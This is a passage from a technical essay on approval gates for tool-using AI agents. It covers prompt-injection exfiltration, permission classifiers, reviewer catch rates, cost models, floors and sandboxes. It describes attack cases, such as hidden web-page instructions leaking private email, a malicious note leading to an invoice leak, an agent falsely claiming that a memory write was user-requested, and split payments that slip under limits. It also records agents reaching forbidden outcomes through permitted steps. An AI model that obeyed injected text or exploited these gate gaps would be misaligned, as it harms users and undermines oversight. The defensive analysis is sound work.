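For example, an agent searches the user's email, reads a web page and then requests a second page. All three calls only read, so a gate could reasonably let them run. But if the first web page contains hidden instructions from an attacker, the agent may send the text of a private email to the attacker's server by putting it in the address of the second request.

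Willison (2025) identifies three capabilities behind such thefts in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may control, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three is vulnerable because language models can't reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions in other text they read. Willison notes that an email tool alone provides the first two, since anyone can send the user a message.

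The Model Context Protocol project treats risk as a property of the whole session, not of any one tool, because users often combine tools from several servers. The project cites a demonstration that combined a calendar server, a malicious event description and a tool for running code. It suggests that a client could track what has happened in a session and tighten its approval rules once the agent has read untrusted content. A company could, for instance, block tools that reach the outside world in any session that has accessed private data. That would prevent the theft in the example but also stop an agent from reading a customer's email and answering it.

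This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent diagnosing a fault in a web service. The agent may change which version of the code is ready for release and where visitors' traffic goes, but it mustn't expose the public to unreviewed code. Either change is fine alone, but making the second after the first would send the public to unreviewed code. A gate with no memory receives the same second call whether or not the first has happened, so it must give the same answer in both cases. This is the `make clean` problem again, except that the missing information is in the session's history instead of a file.

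In tests for *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), an agent broke an overall policy through individually permitted steps in 22 of 60 runs. The paper also describes violations that appear only when someone compares two runs that each comply with the policy. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never flags a compliant one can't detect any of these cross-run violations.

Some harm comes from repetition. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious log entry that causes an agent to restart a service over and over. The agent has permission to restart it, but the service is never available for long. The paper's system sets limits for a whole task. Some come from the user's request, such as a maximum number of emails, and the system blocks any call that exceeds them. Others come from records of similar tasks, and are set at the number of calls that change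 something that was enough for 95% of those tasks. When the agent tries to exceed one of these limits, the system pauses and tells it to reconsider, then raises the limit by half so that the agent can continue if it persists.

RATION reduced successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of four benchmarks, and to 1.4% or less on the other three. The system also restricts individual calls, so these results don't show how much the running totals contributed. Running totals are a good defence against endless restarts, but they wouldn't stop the two changes to the web service, which take only two calls.

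### Showing reviewers how a request came about

If a gate does pass such a call to a person, the approval prompt may omit information the person needs. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Because of a malicious note, the agent instead fills a file called `report.csv` with individual invoice rows, then requests approval to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

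Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens with 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. The first screen briefly described the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated their combined consequence in a sentence or two, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked this statement to the relevant log entries and left the reviewer to compare it with the instructions and judge whether the request violated them.

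| Screen | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. It is uncertain whether the statement of consequences added anything. After adjustment, reviewers who saw the statement approved violations at a rate 7.9 percentage points lower than those who saw the plain log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Of the violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 on each screen. The statement's one or two sentences may be too short to explain such a chain.

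Even with the short description, these reviewers refused 45% of the violations, while Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison. Hossain's volunteers had no other task, answered only 12 requests after two practice trials, and saw a violation every other time. They would probably do worse if violations were rare. The better screens also take time to review. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 prompts would take more than nine hours, so such a screen is practical only if the gate has already removed most of the harmless calls.

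The information on the fourth screen could come from a monitor like the one Hossain and colleagues built, which tracks what data went into each file and treats a new file as containing everything the agent used to make it. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. It caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 of them without its record of those steps.

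The user's instructions also mattered. When the monitor stopped comparing actions with them, it caught 30 of the 80 violations, and its false alarms rose from five to 15. A general warning about sensitive data was less useful than this user's specific request for totals only.

The monitor can also act as a gate. When it blocked everything it flagged or couldn't assess, one small open model carried out a forbidden action in six of 120 attacked runs, down from 52. For a second model, the number fell from 58 to seven. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The check needed no language model and took a median of 24 milliseconds, much faster than CAPER's approver.

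These results depend on complete records of what each tool read and wrote. With some records withheld, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks because the gate blocked whatever the monitor couldn't assess. Such gaps are likely with a shell because a command's text often doesn't show which files it uses. A recording like CAPER's could fill many of these gaps, but neither team tested the two systems together.

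## Comparing the methods by cost, and combining them

Every method of labelling a tool takes some of the user's time and lets some harm through. We can compare the methods by counting the hours people spend answering prompts and the hours they spend repairing damage.

### A simple cost model

An agent makes `N` calls to a multi-purpose tool. A share `p` of them are harmful, and each harmful call that runs causes a loss `L`. Answering one prompt costs `c`. A classifier (here, any rule or model that labels individual calls) has a miss rate `m` and a false-positive rate `f`. Blocking a harmless call costs `b`, usually because the agent has to try again.

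The reviewer's catch rate may depend on the number of prompts, so it needs two symbols. A reviewer who checks every call refuses a share `h` of the harmful ones. A reviewer who checks only flagged calls refuses a share `h'` of the harmful calls among them.

| Method | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Worst-case label, asks about every call | `N × [c + p(1 − h)L]` |
| Typical-use label, lets every call run | `N × pL` |
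| Per-call label, blocks flagged calls | `N × [pmL + (1 − p)fb]` |
| Per-call label, asks about flagged calls | `N × [ac + p(1 − (1 − m)h')L]` |

In the last row, `a` is the share of all calls that the classifier flags, which is `p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f`.

The model assumes that reviewers approve every harmless call, that all harmful calls do the same amount of damage, and that a blocked call does none. It also leaves out the cost of running the classifier.

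### One session under each method

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 calls, five of them harmful. The classifier misses 17% of harmful calls and flags 0.4% of harmless ones, as Anthropic reported for auto mode in March 2026. The reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful calls, like the paid testers in Anthropic's later study. Answering a prompt takes eight seconds, about the average for Yan's participants when they had to approve everything. For illustration, suppose also that a false block wastes 30 seconds and a harmful call takes an hour to repair.

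| Method | Prompts | False blocks | Harmful calls that run | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about every call | 1,000 | 0 | 4.3 | 6.5 hours |
| Lets every call run | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5.0 hours |
| Blocks flagged calls | 0 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.9 hours |
| Asks about flagged calls, `h'` = 13.6% | 8 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.5 hours |
| Asks about flagged calls, `h'` = 50% | 8 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 hours |

These rates come from different tests and only illustrate the model. The five harmful calls and the 50% are assumptions.

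In this example, asking about every call leads to a greater total loss than having no gate. Asking reduces the loss only if `phL` is greater than `c`, so the loss from a harmful call would have to exceed the time taken by 1,471 prompts, or about 3.3 hours. If the reviewer caught every harmful call, the break-even point would be 200 prompts, or 27 minutes.

Blocking seems to waste little time because this classifier rarely flags a harmless call. At the rates Ji and colleagues measured on deliberately ambiguous tasks (70.3% misses and 31.9% false positives among the calls the classifier judged), the classifier would let 3.5 harmful calls run and block 317 harmless ones. The total would be 6.2 hours, again more than with no gate. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a classifier's published rates will hold for a different kind of work.

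A blocked call may also lead to harm later, because the agent can try something else. *agent-risk* (2026) used a log of 7,200 episodes to examine gates that let an agent continue after a refusal. Under a rule fixed in advance, a gate passed only if harm was low enough and task success high enough. Assuming that the agent stops at each block would have meant approving a gate that failed the same rule in live runs. If the agent in our example still did the damage after one in five correct blocks, the expected number of harmful calls would rise from 0.85 to about 1.7.

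### When asking about fewer calls reduces harm

If the gate asks about everything, the reviewer stops a share `h` of the harmful calls. If it asks only about flagged calls, the reviewer never sees the ones the classifier missed and stops a share `(1 − m)h'`. Asking about fewer calls therefore reduces harm only if

`(1 − m)h' > h`

With the rates above, `h'` must exceed `0.136 / 0.83`, or 16.4%. If the reviewer is no more attentive than before, the shorter list of prompts leaves 4.4 harmful calls instead of 4.3.

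In Anthropic's test, the testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If they had decided only about those 937 and made the same decisions, they would have stopped 13.0% of all 1,053 commands instead of 13.6%, so any improvement would have to come from closer reading.

About half of the eight prompts concern a harmful call, compared with one in 200 when every call triggers a prompt. This better targeting may not make people review the prompts more carefully. Yan found no improvement in scrutiny when participants received fewer prompts. The simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on approval prompts for agents, don't settle the question either, because their ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue.

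Even if `h'` equals `h`, asking only about flagged calls saves 992 prompts but lets through 0.12 more harmful calls on average. Asking about every call is then worthwhile only if preventing one harmful call is worth more than about 8,600 prompts, or 19 hours of work. Preventing the deletion of a build folder is unlikely to be worth that much, but protecting a production database could easily be.

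An organisation can measure its own reviewers' catch rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known-bad actions into the stream of approval requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload. If requests exceed the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers.

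Test prompts are practical if the gate rarely triggers prompts. Adding two per 1,000 calls would raise the number of prompts in the example from eight to ten, but collecting 100 test results would take 50,000 calls.

### When a careful reviewer does better than blocking

Automatic blocking lets through a share `m` of the harmful calls, and a reviewer who sees every call lets through `1 − h`. The reviewer is therefore safer if

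`h > 1 − m`

If the miss rate is 17%, the reviewer must catch more than 83%. None of the groups in the earlier human studies came close to that, but those studies didn't test an expert carefully checking changes to their own production server. On tasks as ambiguous as those in Ji and colleagues' study, the reviewer would need to catch only 30%.

A safer method can take more time than it is worth. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of harmful calls but needs 33 seconds per prompt, the median time for the most informative approval screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Reviewing 1,000 calls takes about nine hours and lets 0.5 harmful calls through, compared with 0.85 under automatic blocking. The extra review is worthwhile only if preventing one harmful call is worth more than about 26 hours of review. That may be true for a database migration that could destroy customer records,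 but few people would spend nine hours protecting a test folder.

### Setting a threshold when errors have unequal costs

Some classifiers estimate the probability `q` that a call is harmful. Compared with letting the call run, a prompt saves `q × h' × L` on average and costs `c`, so the gate should ask if

`q > c / (h'L)`

If a prompt takes eight seconds and the loss is one hour, the threshold is 0.22% for a reviewer who catches everything and 1.6% for one who catches 13.6%. Each prompt prevents less harm when the reviewer is inattentive, which is a reason to ask less often. The gate may then need to block more calls instead of asking about them.

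DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule for a reviewer who is always right. An agent should hand over a decision when its chance of being correct falls below

`1 − (cost of review / cost of an error)`

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 75% sure.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for an unreliable helper, a senior agent to which a junior agent can pass its task. If finishing the task itself would add no further cost, the junior should pass it on when its own chance of success is below the senior's reliability minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the loss from an error. If the senior is right 90% of the time and asking costs 1% of the loss, the threshold is 89%. An approver's reliability enters the approval formula differently, because a poor senior can replace a correct answer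 with a wrong one, while an inattentive approver usually lets the call run, as it would have without a prompt.

The share of harmful calls also affects which policy costs less. Turan assigns a cost of 50 to running an action that the gate should have blocked, 5 to running one that needed approval, and 1 to a needless prompt or a prompt about an action that should be blocked. Two thirds of Turan's 125 test actions were dangerous. If the reviewer never errs, asking about all of them costs 73, while letting them all run costs 1,810. In a session of 1,000 calls with five that the gate should block, asking about every call costs 1,000 and asking about none costs 250. A policy tuned on a test set full of dangerous actions can therefore ask far too often in ordinary use.

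Reviewers may not agree on what share of actions is harmful. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It labeled 45 safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one.

A language model left to decide whether to ask will apply a threshold that nobody chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini handed over half its decisions when the accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as a review raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. When the model could also reason at length, the share rose to 78.8%.

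A developer can instead have the model estimate the probability and apply the threshold in ordinary code. That requires reliable estimates, and the models were overconfident in 66% of the cases that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju examined. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, uses a second model to score how likely the first is to be right. A person takes over when the score falls below a cutoff. The researchers choose the cutoff by comparing costs on separate validation examples, so the score doesn't have to be an accurate probability.

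The best threshold differs between risk classes because `L` differs. In the example, using only the first stage of Anthropic's classifier would prevent about 0.5 more harmful calls than using both stages, but would cause 81 more false blocks. That is worthwhile if a harmful call does more damage than 155 false blocks, which take about 78 minutes in total at 30 seconds each. A gate could therefore use the first stage alone for destructive calls and both stages for reversible changes.

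### Lowering the worst-case label only on evidence

A gate doesn't have to choose one method. It can start with the tool's worst-case label and let a per-call check lower it:

`class(call) = max { floor(call), checked(call) }`

Here `checked(call)` is the class that the evidence about the call supports, or the tool's worst-case class if there is no evidence. `floor(call)` is a minimum class that fixed rules assign to certain calls, regardless of other evidence.

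Starting from the worst case protects against gaps in a list of dangerous commands. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first applies rules for blocking, then rules for allowing, and sends everything else to a person. The drawback is that the person gets extra prompts about unlisted programs.

Good evidence might be an `action` argument of `read`, an annotation from a trusted server, or the observed effects of a trial run. The agent's own account isn't good evidence. In one scenario in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an agent wrote to its memory and claimed that the user had requested it. The policy let such writes run without asking for approval, so the attack succeeded under every approval design tested.

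A call can also be dangerous in more than one way. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, proposes separate scores for the confidentiality of the data, the difficulty of undoing the action and how far its effects could spread. The call's risk is the highest of the three. Using the highest score avoids the weakness of CARE's weighted sum, which can give a low total to a command with one very dangerous feature.

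A gate that uses two checkers can likewise take the higher of their labels. Fewer harmful calls get through, but each checker adds its own false alarms. Suppose we combine the example's classifier with a rule-based checker that misses 24% of harmful calls and flags 0.9% of harmless ones, as CARE did in its main test. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss 4% of harmful calls and flag 1.3% of harmless ones. In practice they would miss more, because both have trouble with the same calls, such as `make clean`.

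### Treating unreadable calls as the worst case

A per-call check sometimes fails to produce an answer, for example because the parser can't interpret part of the command or the classifier times out. If the gate let such calls run, an agent or attacker could get past it by writing a command that the check can't handle.

Anthropic documents several examples of the safer choice. In auto mode, if the classifier can't find the value of the variable `VAR` in the conversation, it blocks `rm -rf "$VAR"`, which deletes the folder named in `VAR`. Claude Code also doesn't automatically approve some commands that its parser might interpret differently from the shell, in case the parser missed a deletion.

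Asking a person about every unreadable call could undo much of the benefit of per-call labels. If the gate couldn't read 5% of the harmless calls in the example, it would send about 50 more prompts, and the share of prompts that concern a harmful call would fall from about half to 7%. Returning the call to the agent is often better. In the `rm -rf "$VAR"` case, Claude can find out which folder the variable names and, without involving the user, propose the command again with the exact path so that the classifier can judge it.

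This rule works only when the check flags its uncertainty. Yan's fallback for low-confidence labels caught few of the mistakes because the model's confidence was usually high.

Designers may also make an exception for users who have accepted the risk. *Metis* (2026), a system that controls the tool calls of software agents, has a mode that bypasses prompts. In this mode, a call that passes the fixed checks normally runs despite a classifier error, because the user explicitly chose the mode.

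### Classes that no per-call label can lower

A floor limits the damage when a classifier misjudges the user's consent. It also protects against an old allow rule that covers more than the user remembers.

Metis runs its checks on certain protected paths and on attempts to read secrets before it applies the user's rules. Its planning mode also takes priority over those rules, so an earlier approval can't authorise a change while the agent is meant only to plan.

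In Claude Code, the floor covers the `rm` and `rmdir` commands that no allow rule can approve, including those that would delete a top-level system folder or the folder the agent is working in. By default, auto mode doesn't let the classifier decide on these commands. Claude Code prompts the user at the terminal instead and denies the command if there is no response within two minutes, so an unattended session can continue without it. After three such prompts go unanswered, Claude Code denies further commands of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message.

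A floor that leads to a prompt still depends on the reviewer. For some actions, it is better to block the call outright, as Anthropic does for sending secrets to outsiders. Where people need to decide, the gate can give them more choices than yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person change an action's parameters before it runs. A reviewer who notices a wrong folder could correct the path instead of refusing the call.

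Floors should cover few calls, or they bring back the prompts that per-call labels removed. They also need running totals for harm that builds up gradually. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attacker split a payment into pieces small enough to need no approval, which always worked without a limit on the total and always failed with one.

### Making the worst case smaller

The other designs try to identify dangerous calls. A sandbox reduces `L`, so even a missed call does less damage.

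Suppose 928 of the 1,000 calls run inside a sandbox without review, the same proportion as in OpenAI's sample of Codex actions, and the classifier judges the other 72. Assume that harmful calls are spread evenly and that restoring a snapshot cuts the repair time inside the sandbox from an hour to five minutes. The expected damage is then about 27 minutes, compared with 51 minutes when the classifier judges every call without a sandbox. The classifier also makes 0.3 false blocks instead of four.

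Harmful calls probably aren't spread evenly, since an agent often needs to leave the sandbox to do something with outside effects. If all five harmful calls were outside it, the sandbox would save nothing in this calculation.

A sandbox also protects only what it excludes or can restore. Wu and colleagues point out that Codex's automatic reviewer, in the default sandbox, checks only requests that leave the workspace. Most of the harms in their tests happened inside the workspace, so the reviewer would not have checked them.

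The gate can widen the sandbox for one call at a time. Claude Code's sandboxed commands have no network access by default. In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts that a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. If the classifier approves, Claude Code lets only that command reach those hosts. An allow rule for the command can't bypass this review, because the rule covers the command but not its hosts.

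### The file manager and the shell again

The table applies the combined design to `manage_files` and a shell. As before, the gate runs read-only calls and reversible changes, and requires confirmation for destructive ones.

| Call | What determines the class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `manage_files`: read `notes.txt` | the `action` argument | runs |
| `manage_files`: move `notes.txt` to `archive/` | a trusted server confirms that no file is in the way | runs |
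| `manage_files`: the same move, but the server doesn't answer | no evidence, so the worst case applies | asks |
| `manage_files`: delete `notes.txt` | the `action` argument | asks |
| shell: `find build -type f` | a rule that recognises the command and its options | runs |
| shell: `find build -type f -delete` | the `-delete` option | asks |
| shell: `rm -rf "$VAR"`, value unknown | no readable target, so the worst case applies | returns to the agent for an exact path |
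| shell: `make clean`, in a sandbox with a snapshot | a trial run changes only files that the build can recreate | runs |
| shell: `make clean`, without a sandbox | no evidence, so the worst case applies | asks |
| shell: `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the home folder | a floor | asks, and denies if nobody answers |

The two tools still need different amounts of work. The shell needs a parser, a sandbox and probably a classifier, and someone has to maintain all three. For `manage_files`, the developer could change the tool so that `delete` moves files to a recycle folder and `move` refuses to overwrite anything. If nothing empties the recycle folder automatically, the worst call the tool accepts is a reversible change. A fixed label would then be accurate enough, and the gate could let every call run.
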